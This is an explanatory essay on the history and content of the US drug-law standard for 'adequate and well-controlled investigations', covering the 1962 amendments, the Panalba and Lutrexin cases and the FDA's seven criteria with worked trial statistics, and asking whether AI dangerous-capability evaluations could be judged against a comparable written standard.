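# The "adequate and well-controlled investigations" standard in drug law as a model for AI testing

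## What is an adequate and well-controlled investigation, and what does it have to do with AI testing?

In United States drug law, an adequate and well-controlled investigation is a study designed so that readers can distinguish a drug's effects from everything else that might make patients better. Since 1962, companies have needed such studies to get a new drug approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that reviews drugs, has had a written list of their characteristics since 1970, and courts have let it reject applications based on that list.

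Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also run tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It is an open question whether the law could define a sound test of this kind as concretely as it defines a sound drug trial.

### The words of the statute

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the U.S. government to refuse any new drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of its effect. The law defined this as "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug has "the effect it purports or is represented to have" when patients take it as the label directs.

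The definition specifies a kind of study rather than a degree of certainty. Suzanne Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history on the agency's website, points out that Congress chose not to use stronger legal formulas such as "preponderance of evidence" and "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". A new drug also did not have to work better than the drugs already on sale. By her account, the law's strength came from its requirement about methods, which came out of a last-minute compromise. Congress defined neither "adequate" nor "well-controlled", although witnesses had told it that control groups, random allocation of patients and precautions against bias were the minimum. The FDA supplied the details eight years later.

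Experts must do the investigating, and the conclusion must be one that people with their "scientific training and experience" could draw. The word "could" allows a drug to pass even when two competent pharmacologists read the same trials differently, as long as the favourable reading is a responsible one.

The company proposes the wording of a drug's label, and that wording determines what the company has to show. If the company claims on the label that a pill lowers blood pressure, its trials have to show this effect in the patients and at the doses described there. They do not have to show that the pill reduces strokes unless the company claims that too. Without such a claim, nobody could judge whether a study was adequate, because an adequate study is one that is sufficient to support the claim.

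All of this concerns effectiveness, which the 1962 law treats more concretely than safety. For safety, the same section of the Act requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but does not define an adequate test. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the standard to AI, because a test for dangerous abilities looks much more like a safety test than like proof of a benefit.

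### How a useless tablet can look good

According to the FDA's regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010 edition), the purpose of a drug trial is to distinguish the drug's effect from anything else that could explain the result. The illness may change by itself, patients may respond to the mere fact of being treated (the placebo effect), and the people observing them may be biased.

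Suppose that 70 in 100 patients with some illness recover within two weeks, whatever treatment they get. A company gives 100 of these patients a tablet that has no effect, 70 recover, and the company reports a success rate of 70 per cent. Before 1962 the FDA saw a lot of evidence like this. Junod quotes William Goodrich, a former chief counsel of the agency, recalling what doctors wrote back after a company had left them free samples: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

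The company needs a control, a comparison condition that shows what would have happened without the tablet. If another 100 patients go without it and 70 of them also recover, the results give no evidence that the tablet works.

A control group can still mislead if a doctor decides who goes into it. Suppose half of the 200 patients have a mild form of the illness, from which 90% recover, and half have a severe form, from which 50% recover. The doctor would rather not experiment on the very sick, so he gives the tablet to 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones. In this group, 72 mild cases and 10 severe ones recover, for a total of 82. The control group gets the other 20 mild cases and 80 severe ones, of whom 18 and 40 recover, for a total of 58. The tablet seems to have cured 24 people, even though it does nothing. Junod describes picking the healthier patients for the new treatment as a well-known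 form of bias.

Randomisation deals with it by assigning patients to groups by chance. Each group then gets about 50 mild and 50 severe cases, and about 70 patients recover in each. Any difference that remains between the groups before treatment is due to chance, and a statistician can calculate how large it is likely to be. The British statistician A. Bradford Hill assigned patients this way in his trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. He justified this partly on the grounds that post-war Britain could not afford enough streptomycin for everyone. The practice spread slowly, and one expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group.

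Hope can also make a drug look effective. Patients who know they are taking the new tablet expect to feel better, and some will say they do. The doctor who questions them may also hope the tablet works. If ten patients in each group are on the borderline between ill and well, and the doctor counts all ten as recovered in the tablet group and none in the other, the result is a ten-point gap that the drug did not cause. So the company gives control patients a placebo, an inactive preparation that looks like the real tablet, and keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which. This is called blinding, or double-blinding when it covers both patients and doctors. Hill's trial did not use it, because streptomycin had to be injected and the researchers did not want to inject people with an inactive substance. According to Junod, this made little difference to the result.

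The last problem is that the company can choose which results to report. It could look at fever, cough and sleep, after three days, a week and two weeks, in men, in women and in the over-sixties. If it makes twenty independent comparisons, each with a one-in-twenty chance of showing a difference where there is none, the chance of at least one false difference, for or against the tablet, is about 64 per cent. The company could then publish only the comparisons that favour the tablet. A prespecified analysis removes that choice by having the company write down, before anyone has seen the results, what it will count, when, and how it will compare the groups.

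### How companies test what an AI model can do

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs certain tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the term in roughly this way. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. The evaluations discussed here test for abilities that could cause severe harm, chiefly with chemical and biological agents or in attacks on computer systems.

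The simplest AI test is a set of questions. The model picks from several answers or writes its own, and a person, a program or a second AI model marks them. Much of the appeal of these sets is that they are cheap to rerun on the next model. They are also easy to spoil, because a model whose training data included the questions may score higher than it would on new ones.

In other tests, the model works through a task step by step on its own, using tools such as a web browser or the means to run code. It does this inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that prevents it from damaging anything outside. In cybersecurity, the task is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find hidden information or get past a defence.

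An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Some participants attempt the task with the model's help, and others use the means they would have had anyway, typically an internet search. This is the AI test most like a drug trial, because the participants are the subjects, the model is the treatment and the search engine is the control. Researchers often assign participants to the two groups at random. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, mentions an uplift trial in which the AI company Anthropic measured how much its model helped people plan for and acquire biological weapons.

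The score in any of these tests depends on elicitation as well as on the model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. Without it, a test can badly understate what the model can do. The model may misread a clumsy instruction, or refuse to answer because its developer trained it to, and a refusal scores the same as ignorance. But if testers refine their prompts on the same questions they will report, they fit the prompts to those questions and the score comes out too high. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with a few for trying things out, most for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Testers should not look at this last set beforehand. This serves much the same purpose as a prespecified analysis.

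The harness is the software around the model during a test. It gives the model its instructions, connects it to its tools and keeps track of what it has done. Two laboratories that test the same model in different harnesses are in effect testing different systems, so a report that names only the model leaves out part of what produced the score.

Companies act on these scores. Many have published safety frameworks, which are sets of commitments that typically take the form "if our model can do this, we will take that precaution". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers use capability assessments to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, several developers released recent models with additional safeguards because they could not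 rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards was probably the right response to uncertain evidence, but it also shows how much can depend on whether a test is good enough to rule out a danger. Even a good test has limits, and the same report warns that scores on standard question sets cannot by themselves reliably predict real-world risk.

### Permission and proof

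People who want stricter rules for AI sometimes ask for "an FDA for AI". The phrase conflates the question of who may permit a release with the question of what counts as evidence. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". They describe the core of such a regime as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The company has to test, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

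AI testing can have a standard of evidence without a licensing requirement. Carpenter and Ezell point to American executive order 14110, which required developers to report certain test results to the government without needing its approval, and to standards bodies that write testing guidelines but have no power to block anything. A definition of adequate evidence could serve a disclosure law, a court or a company's own safety framework as well as a licensing agency. The subject here is what counts as evidence. Whether AI models should need a licence is a separate question, which matters here only where the definition depends on the answer.

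Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's ability to write rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. Drug companies follow the FDA's methods closely because they need its approval, and because they will submit another drug in a few years and want the agency to think well of them. This seems right about why companies obey, but it doesn't settle what the rules should say. On that point, they also note that the FDA took many of its ideas about good trials from developments outside the agency, in pharmacology and cancer research.

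### What an outsider can tell from a report

The FDA expects the report of a drug study to give "sufficient details of study design, conduct, and analysis to allow critical evaluation", so that a qualified reader who took no part in the study can determine from the report alone whether the study has the characteristics on the list. What a submission shows on paper also matters legally. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court repeated the Supreme Court's caution that the agency may not deny a company a hearing if its rules are too imprecise to show, "from the face of the submission", that the evidence falls short.

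Published reports on AI models often give readers much less information. McCaslin and colleagues found that they frequently leave out basic details of method, and that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, a poor attempt to elicit its abilities, or safeguards that were active during the test. Outside testers do not always supply the missing details. Companies' reports often mention them only in general terms, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published one risk report that used confidential information from four companies. It did not need their approval to publish, but it still removed some supporting context without marking each omission, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

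AI companies have a good reason to leave some details out of their public reports, because the details of a biological weapons test could help someone who wants the weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that in such cases an independent body should see the full account and vouch for it publicly. The comparison with drugs is also a little unfair to AI companies, because an FDA reviewer works from the drug company's whole application, which Carpenter and Ezell call massive, rather than a public summary. The fair comparison is with the fullest report an AI company could give a reviewer in confidence.

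Fuller reports would not guarantee better tests. McCaslin and colleagues propose a checklist of what to report, including the exact version of the model, the number of questions, the methods of elicitation and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They say explicitly that it covers the quality of the reporting and not the quality of the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes another reporting scheme, warns that developers may treat complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous evaluation. A company could fully report a test that consisted of only eight easy questions. A drug reviewer can compare an equally complete study report with a list of required characteristics, and can often say that the study fails. Could an outsider tell from a complete report whether an AI evaluation was adequate?

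## How did a phrase in a 1962 statute become a test that courts enforce?

For most of the twentieth century, an outsider could not have judged whether a drug study was adequate. American law did not require companies to test new drugs until 1938, a year after one company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested the liquid on animals or patients. The *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* of 1938 required "adequate tests" for safety but did not define the phrase, and it still doesn't. A company could start selling its drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

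FDA officials already had reason to distrust what drug makers offered as proof. In the mid-1930s they had gone to court over Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that its maker sold as a cure for diabetes. In his defense, he produced letters from grateful customers. According to Junod, the officials set some of these letters beside the death certificates of the writers, all of whom had died of diabetes. The officials still lost, because the law then required proof that the maker intended to defraud his customers, and the court decided that he did not.

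The 1938 Act removed the need to prove fraud, but it did little to improve the evidence that companies submitted. Goodrich, the FDA's former chief counsel, remembered their submissions as "essentially a bunch of testimonials". The FDA rejected some worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes by calling them unsafe, but it could not use that argument against a drug that was ineffective but harmless.

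One such case concerned Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the drug's history in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). In the early 1950s the FDA told the manufacturer, Hynson, that its studies were not controlled well enough to support its claims, and urged it not to recommend the drug for threatened miscarriage. The FDA still let the application take effect, because the Act allowed it to consider only safety.

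### The compromise of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in the late 1950s, after he and his staff found very high markups on prescription drugs. The companies answered that research was expensive. Goodrich later said they had "stepped right into the bear trap", because their answer drew attention to the research itself. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that research produces many failures, and added that the companies "market so many of their failures".

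Kefauver and four other senators argued that the law should address drugs that are safe but do nothing, because doctors usually prescribe such a drug in place of an older one that works. Chief Judge Phillips (1970) quoted their report in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch*, when his court had to decide what the 1962 law meant.

Kefauver introduced his bill in April 1961. Later that year, doctors discovered that thalidomide, a popular sleeping drug in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market, but the company had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. A Senate committee had approved a version of the bill in July 1962. It then reconsidered the bill and proposed further amendments on August 20. The Senate passed it three days later without a dissenting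 vote, and it became law on October 10.

People remember the 1962 law for its test of effectiveness, even though the thalidomide disaster that preceded it was a failure of safety. Proof that thalidomide helped people sleep would not have revealed that it caused birth defects. The case for testing effectiveness came largely from Kefauver's hearings, but the law got the votes to pass because of thalidomide.

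The Senate committee had considered a stricter standard of proof, according to its report, which Judge Russell (1972) quoted in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*. That standard would have required a claim for a drug to represent the preponderant view of experts. The committee rejected it because responsible people would "frequently, if not usually" disagree about drugs. The standard it chose gave the company the benefit of the doubt about what its studies meant, but the FDA could still reject a claim if the investigations were not adequate or not well controlled, if the investigators were not qualified, or if the conclusion did not fairly follow.

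According to Richard Harris's history of the negotiations, which Junod cites, the drug industry did not fully appreciate the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations" when it agreed to it. A lawyer for the government department that oversaw the FDA saw its importance at once, remarking that the wording "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'". The phrase did give the government that power, but "adequate" turned out to be one of the hardest words to enforce.

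### Four thousand old drugs

For almost seven years after the law took effect, companies had no written definition of "adequate and well-controlled investigations." Most of the guidance they got came from the letters the FDA sent to explain why it had rejected an application. FDA staff deliberately kept their distance because they worried that if they helped design a trial, they couldn't judge its results neutrally.

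The FDA could tolerate this vagueness for new drugs, because a new drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it, and a company that misunderstood the standard bore the delay. Congress had also applied the effectiveness test to old drugs, after a two-year grace period. But because those drugs were already on sale and would stay there until the FDA completed the steps for withdrawing them, vagueness and delay helped the companies that sold them.

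By the U.S. Supreme Court's count, the FDA had let 9,457 drug applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market. Other manufacturers sold thousands of copies without applying. By one estimate, there were five identical or similar products for every drug with an application in effect.

In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to review the drugs, in what became known as the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty expert panels each reviewed one class of drugs, using the FDA's files, the published literature, material from the manufacturers and their own knowledge. They gave each claim one of six ratings: effective, effective with a qualification, probably effective, possibly effective, ineffective, or ineffective as a fixed combination. The last rating was for products that combined several drugs without good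 reason to believe each one contributed.

For Lutrexin, Hynson sent the panel a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel rated the drug "possibly effective" and found the documentation inadequate.

The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims and found that 70 per cent lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 of the 4,000 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. These figures measure the quality of the evidence more than the quality of the drugs, because without a proper study nobody could tell whether a drug worked.

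The FDA then had to act on the ratings. The law required it to give a company "due notice and opportunity for hearing" before withdrawing a drug, and the companies wanted a formal hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. A typical drug application filled about 30 volumes, a stack ten to twelve feet high. Hamilton (1971), a law professor who studied the agency's hearings, mentioned two recent proceedings that had taken more than ten years. Over 3,500 drugs had at least one claim that the panels did not rate effective, so even at one hearing a week, the FDA would have needed almost seventy years to hear every case.

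Some companies would have dropped a claim from the label or withdrawn an old product rather than insist on a hearing. But a company could keep selling its drug during the hearing, so the companies with the most popular drugs had the most to gain from asking for one.

### Panalba

The first big test was over Panalba, a fixed combination of two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in one capsule. The Upjohn Company had sold it since 1957. Thirty experts from the Drug Efficacy Study unanimously judged Panalba and its sister products ineffective as fixed combinations, and noted that novobiocin often caused rashes and liver problems. So patients took on the risks of a second antibiotic without evidence that it added anything to the first.

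In December 1968 the FDA announced that it intended to take the products off the market and asked for evidence in their favour. Many doctors wrote letters of support. Upjohn said it had no new data from controlled studies and would need about two years to produce them. When the FDA ordered the withdrawal in May 1969, Upjohn persuaded a federal court in Michigan to block it until the agency had dealt with the company's objections. The FDA heard Upjohn's lawyers and medical spokesman in August, refused a full hearing with witnesses, and issued its final order in September.

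Upjohn relied on Panalba's success in the market and on a set of 54 documents. It cited the 23,000 doctors who regularly prescribed Panalba products and the more than 750 million doses patients had taken. Herbert Ley, the FDA's commissioner, found only three studies in the documents that had even partial controls.

Ley found several flaws in the report of one of these studies, which compared bronchitis patients who took tetracycline alone with those who took Albamycin-T, another Upjohn combination of tetracycline and novobiocin. The study had 143 patients, but a table in the report accounted for only 123. In that table, 3 of the 63 patients on tetracycline (about 5 per cent) had bronchitis for the first time, compared with 9 of the 60 on the combination (15 per cent). A first attack probably clears up more easily than a chronic infection, so the combination had an advantage from the start.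 The report was also vague about how the researchers had assigned patients to the groups. Ley concluded that the study as a whole was uncontrolled, "even though a control group was technically present".

Ley could establish all of this without hearing witnesses. Upjohn wanted to cross-examine the panel members who had rated its products, and Ley replied that "no amount of examination and cross-examination" could turn the studies into something they were not. Testimony cannot change whether a study had a control group.

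Upjohn appealed, and the appeals court ruled for the FDA in February 1970. Judge Phillips called the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing the most difficult issue in the case. He held that the FDA could require a company to show that it had adequate and well-controlled investigations to present before it granted a hearing. The judges examined the 54 documents themselves and agreed that none qualified. As for the 750 million doses, Phillips held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence on their own. He quoted Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the streptomycin trial, who had said that in medicine "there is no magical safety in numbers".

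### The rules of 1969 and 1970

Upjohn had a better complaint about timing. The FDA first published a written description of an adequate and well-controlled investigation on September 19, 1969, the same day it published the final order against Panalba, under which Upjohn lost its products.

Phillips was not persuaded. He pointed out that the company had known since October 1966 that the FDA wanted its best evidence, and he said the new rules "correctly elucidate what Congress itself has plainly written". That seems generous to Congress, which had left both "adequate" and "well-controlled" undefined. But his conclusion about Upjohn doesn't depend on that claim, because the company had no controlled study that would have passed under a looser definition.

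Other companies had not had Upjohn's long correspondence with the agency. Their trade association sued in Delaware, and in January 1970, six weeks before the decision in Upjohn's case, Judge Latchum ordered the FDA on procedural grounds not to enforce the rules (*Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch*, 1970). The *Administrative Procedure Act* generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule binds anyone. The FDA had labelled its rules "procedural and interpretative" and put them into effect on publication. Phillips acknowledged the Delaware ruling but declined to follow it to the extent that it conflicted with his own decision, since Upjohn at least had received enough notice.

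The FDA reissued the rules on May 8, 1970, and the association sued again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Latchum was again the judge, and he ruled against the association that October in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

The second version differs from the first in ways that made it easier to defend:

- In 1969, a study had to assign patients to groups "without bias", which no researcher can guarantee. In 1970, it had to do so "in such a way as to minimize bias".
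- The 1969 rules recognised three kinds of control. The 1970 rules added a fourth, a comparison with patients who get no treatment.
- In 1969, uncontrolled studies were "not acceptable evidence". In 1970, they were not acceptable "as the sole basis" for approval, but could support better studies.
- The 1970 rules allowed the FDA to waive any criterion for a particular study, if the company could explain why it did not fit and what the researchers had done instead.

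The waiver is the most important provision for anyone writing rules of this kind. A fixed list of requirements will sometimes exclude a good study, and a critic can always invent an example. With a waiver, the FDA could answer that a company with such a study should apply for an exception and give its reasons.

### How written criteria replaced a hearing

The 1969 and 1970 rules also changed the procedure for hearings. A company that wanted a hearing had to present specific facts showing "a genuine and substantial issue of fact". If it could not identify any adequate and well-controlled study, the commissioner could refuse the hearing and withdraw the drug based on the written record alone.

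A similar court procedure, summary judgment, lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the parties do not dispute any fact that could change the outcome. In *Summary Decision in Agency Adjudication*, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that other agencies with many cases use such a procedure to avoid unnecessary hearings.

The procedure would have been nearly useless to the FDA without written criteria. If the law required only an "adequate" study, the company and the FDA could each find a professor to swear to their side, and that genuine dispute would get the company its hearing. But if a rule requires the report to state precisely what the control was, and the report doesn't mention one, the professor's opinion no longer matters.

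By the end of 1971 the FDA had used its new power to dispose of dozens of requests for hearings, and had not granted one. That record is worrying, because a right to a hearing has little value if no company gets one. Junod quotes a legal casebook by Richard Merrill and Peter Barton Hutt, who thought that few studies from before 1962 could have met the criteria. They also thought that the FDA had begun with the easiest targets, the drugs that the panels had rated ineffective, and saw that a company would need an overwhelming case to get even one hearing.

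### Lutrexin reaches the Supreme Court

Hynson had asked for its hearing before the 1970 rules existed and had waited more than a year. When the rules came out, the FDA suggested that Hynson amend its request to meet them. Hynson protested that it did not have to, but submitted a considerable amount of clinical material. The commissioner refused the hearing and withdrew approval of Lutrexin.

Hynson's evidence was better than Upjohn's. It included studies from recognised medical journals, and a former director of the FDA's Bureau of Medicine had described the company's tests as well controlled. The commissioner objected to each study. Two left unclear how many patients were taking other medicines and did not explain their statistical methods. An unpublished study did not document the past cases that served as its control. In one report, a professor of obstetrics did not state how he had selected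 his patients. In another, the method of selection did not show that the women were in premature labour.

The appeals court ruled for Hynson in 1972. Russell accepted that the objections might have some validity, but he thought they should be addressed at a hearing, where the authors could explain what they had done. He also thought the FDA's approach made hearings pointless, because a company had to convince the commissioner before it could have one, and a commissioner who was convinced would not be withdrawing the drug. To get a hearing, the company needed only to offer evidence that, if accepted, would support a finding of effectiveness.

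The Supreme Court took the case together with several others about old drugs, and in 1973 the FDA won nearly everything it wanted. The Court upheld the use of the criteria and noted that no party disputed that they expressed "well-established principles of scientific investigation". It said they were justified by Congress's concern that doctors' impressions of a drug, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". It also upheld the refusal of hearings, reasoning that the FDA could never carry out the review Congress had ordered if it had to hold one for every drug the panels had questioned. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, a later appeals court described the same approach for animal drugs and quoted the rule from Hynson's case that no hearing is due "when it appears conclusively from the applicant's 'pleadings' that the application cannot succeed".

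The Court also closed a way around the criteria. The Act applied to "new" drugs, and a drug could stop being new if experts generally recognised it as safe and effective. Hynson argued that doctors' testimony and the existing literature could establish this recognition. If the Court had agreed, a company without a single controlled study could have avoided the test by finding enough doctors to vouch for its drug. The Court held that general recognition requires at least the same substantial evidence as approval.

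Hynson still got its hearing. The justices said that a court reviewing a refusal to hold a hearing must ask whether the commissioner has described the study accurately, and whether the defects he found "conclusively render the study inadequate or uncontrolled" under the regulations. They disagreed about whether Hynson's studies failed that test, but a majority thought the company had submitted enough. The opinion does not say which study was good enough or why.

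### What a reader can judge from the face of a study

Footnote 17 of the opinion comes closest to an explanation. Under it, the FDA may refuse a hearing only when the company's study fails a precise criterion. The Court's example is the requirement for a summary of the methods of analysis, including any appropriate statistical methods. A "mere reading" of the study shows whether it is totally deficient in this respect.

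The Court contrasted this with the requirement that the method of selecting patients give "adequate assurance that they are suitable for the purposes of the study". It said that "adequate", the word that had so pleased the government's lawyer in 1962, and "suitable" are words that "do not lend themselves to clear-cut definition". A reader may not be able to tell just by reading a study whether it meets the requirement, so the FDA might not be able to refuse a hearing on that ground.

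The vaguer criteria remain in the regulation despite the footnote. The FDA can still reject a study for enrolling unsuitable patients, but it may have to hear the company's witnesses first, a step it can skip when a study fails a precise criterion. Even at a hearing over a vague criterion, both sides at least know what is in dispute.

The commissioner's objections to Lutrexin can be sorted this way, although the Court did not do so. It seems anyone could confirm that the explanation of statistical methods was missing by reading the report. Whether the women were really in premature labour is a medical question, and a competent obstetrician might have had a good answer to it. The commissioner made these objections to different studies, so reading the papers alone may not have been enough to reject every study. That would explain the result, but it is a guess.

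Precision has a drawback that the Court did not discuss. The items that are easiest to check on paper tend to concern whether a report contains something, while many of the most important questions about a study concern its quality. For example, a report can summarize statistical methods that are quite wrong for the data, and a non-specialist will not discover this just by reading it. Ley's analysis of the bronchitis study went beyond checking what was present, because the report happened to contain the numbers that undermined it. If the company had left out the table, he would have had less to work with. To prevent such omissions, the 1970 rules refused any consideration to reports "lacking the details which permit scientific evaluation".

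### Agreement came before the rule

Researchers had worked out most of the criteria long before the FDA needed them. In the 1940s, FDA scientists published an outline of good experimental design in the Journal of the American Medical Association, with a disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". After the streptomycin trial, Hill and his North American colleagues set out general criteria for drug testing, including formal selection of patients, random assignment and blinding. When the FDA wrote its own rules, William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University, wrote the initial draft. Upjohn's medical spokesman, while defending Panalba, conceded that researchers should make quantitative evaluations and had been moving towards them for 10 or 15 years.

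Ordinary practice fell far short of this agreed standard for a good study. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most of the old studies were "inadequate beyond belief" and often had no protocol. The rules helped to close that gap, and the review they made possible eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market, by Junod's count. In court, the FDA only had to persuade judges that a company whose studies had no control group could not insist on a hearing, which was much easier than persuading them that control groups were a good idea.

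The agency had also managed without a definition for as long as it could. It wrote one when it had thousands of drugs to deal with and could not get through the legal procedure without it. That job shaped the criteria, which mostly list what a study's plan and report must contain, because an official was going to check a file against them.

Anyone who wants a comparable definition for AI evaluations would have to decide whether it should guide testers or let an official or a judge reject an evaluation without a long dispute. Words like "adequate" are fine in guidance, but a list used to reject evaluations needs items that a reader can check from the report and that testers have agreed on beforehand. If they haven't, a company whose evaluation fails the list can call respected experts to say that the list is wrong, and the court will have to hear the scientific argument that the FDA's written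 criteria were meant to avoid.

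## What does the drug regulation require of a study?

The criteria that the FDA issued in 1970 were still in force, with slight revisions, in August 2026. The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985), a larger overhaul of its rules, gave them their own section in the federal code, 21 CFR 314.126, which the agency last amended in 2002. The section fills about two printed pages. Under another FDA rule, the agency can refuse to approve a drug that lacks adequate and well-controlled investigations "as defined in § 314.126".

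Paragraph (a) states the purpose of a drug study, which is to separate the drug's effect from changes in the illness itself, from the placebo effect and from biased observation. Paragraph (b) then lists seven characteristics of an adequate and well-controlled study:

1. a clear statement of the study's objectives and a summary of the methods of analysis
2. a design that permits a valid comparison with a control
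3. a method of selecting subjects that gives adequate assurance that they have the disease
4. a method of assigning them to groups that minimises bias
5. adequate measures against bias by subjects, observers and analysts
6. well-defined and reliable methods of assessing how subjects respond
7. an analysis of the results that is adequate to assess the drug's effects

Paragraph (c) allows waivers, (d) concerns the drug itself, and (e) limits the use of uncontrolled studies.

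### A trial that would pass

Suppose a company wants to sell a new tablet for depression. It recruits 400 patients, and a computer randomly assigns 200 to the tablet and 200 to a placebo that looks the same. After eight weeks, interviewers score each patient's symptoms without knowing which treatment the patient took. The company wrote down in advance that a patient counts as a responder if the score has fallen by at least half. In the tablet group, 120 patients respond (60 per cent), compared with 90 in the placebo group (45 per cent).

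The difference is 15 percentage points. Some difference would probably appear even if the tablet did nothing, because two groups of 200 patients rarely do equally well. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. If the tablet did nothing, both groups would share one response rate, and the best estimate of it would be 210 out of 400, or 52.5 per cent. The standard error is then

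√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 points. The observed difference is about three times as large (z ≈ 3.0). If the company repeated the trial many times with a useless tablet, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 3 times in 1,000. That is what a two-sided p-value of 0.003 means.

A statistician needs only the size of each group and its number of responders to calculate the p-value, so it is 0.003 however the company arrived at 120 and 90. But the usual interpretation of that p-value holds only if chance alone decided who got the tablet, the interviewers treated both groups alike, and the company planned this comparison from the start. Most of the seven characteristics exist to make those assumptions true, or at least to let a reader check them.

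### What each requirement prevents

The statement of objectives and methods guards against a company picking its result from many comparisons. Suppose the interviewers had recorded 20 measures, such as sleep, appetite and concentration, and the company had not said in advance which one would count. If 120 tablet patients and 90 placebo patients were sleeping better, the company could report sleep as the main result, and the p-value would still be 0.003. But if the tablet does nothing and the 20 measures are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows a gap this large is about 6 per cent. If the company also looked at three dates and four groupings of patients, it had 240 comparisons to pick from, and the same calculation gives about 50 per cent. Real symptoms overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody can work it out without knowing everything the company tried.

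The regulation is surprisingly lenient about planning the analysis in advance. The protocol, or written plan of the study, "should" describe the proposed analysis. If it doesn't, the company should explain in its report how it chose its methods. According to *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the FDA had even proposed to stop requiring the method of analysis in the protocol, because many older protocols did not contain one. It decided to encourage a plan, reasoning that this reduces bias among analysts and makes researchers consider whether they can collect and analyse the data at all. An explanation written afterwards is weak protection, since a company that has searched through 240 comparisons can usually think of a reason for the one it picked.

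The regulation requires a valid comparison because a useless tablet can seem to work when most patients get better anyway. The FDA also expects the company to describe the study's design precisely, including how long treatment lasted, whether each patient received one treatment or several in turn, and whether the company fixed the number of patients in advance or decided after an interim look at the data. A company that checks the results after every 20 patients and stops as soon as the tablet is ahead has many chances to get a favorable result by luck. The FDA does not reject a study because of interim looks, but the company has to disclose them and account for them in its analysis.

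The rule on selecting subjects guards against testing the drug on the wrong people. If half the 400 patients were temporarily unhappy and did not have depression, the tablet could do nothing for them, and the 15-point difference would shrink to about 7.5 points. The p-value would rise to about 0.13, and an effective drug would appear ineffective. For a drug that prevents a disease, the company needs evidence that its subjects were susceptible to the disease and exposed to it.

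The rule on assigning patients guards against groups that differ from the start, which can happen even if no doctor picks the healthier patients for the tablet. Suppose the company gives the tablet to 200 patients at one clinic, 120 with mild depression and 80 with severe depression. Its control group is 200 patients at another clinic, 60 with mild depression and 140 with severe depression. If 80 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe cases improve whatever they take, the tablet group will have 96 + 24 = 120 responders and the control group 48 + 42 = 90. The company can then report the same 15-point difference and the same p-value of 0.003, even though the tablet did nothing.

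A careful reader could expose this by comparing mild cases with mild cases, if the company had recorded severity. The FDA lists severity among the things on which groups should be comparable, along with age, sex, duration of disease and use of other treatments. Randomisation also prevents systematic differences in things that nobody thought to record. Researchers can combine it with stratification, which here would mean randomising the mild and severe cases separately so that each group gets its share of both.

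Random assignment does not help if hopeful interviewers know which patients are on the tablet. Suppose that in each group 75 patients are clearly better, 65 are clearly not, and 60 are borderline. Blinded interviewers would count about half the borderline cases as responders, which gives 105 in each group. The hopeful interviewers, without lying, could count 45 of the 60 in the tablet group and 15 of the 60 in the control group. The totals are then again 120 and 90, with a p-value of 0.003.

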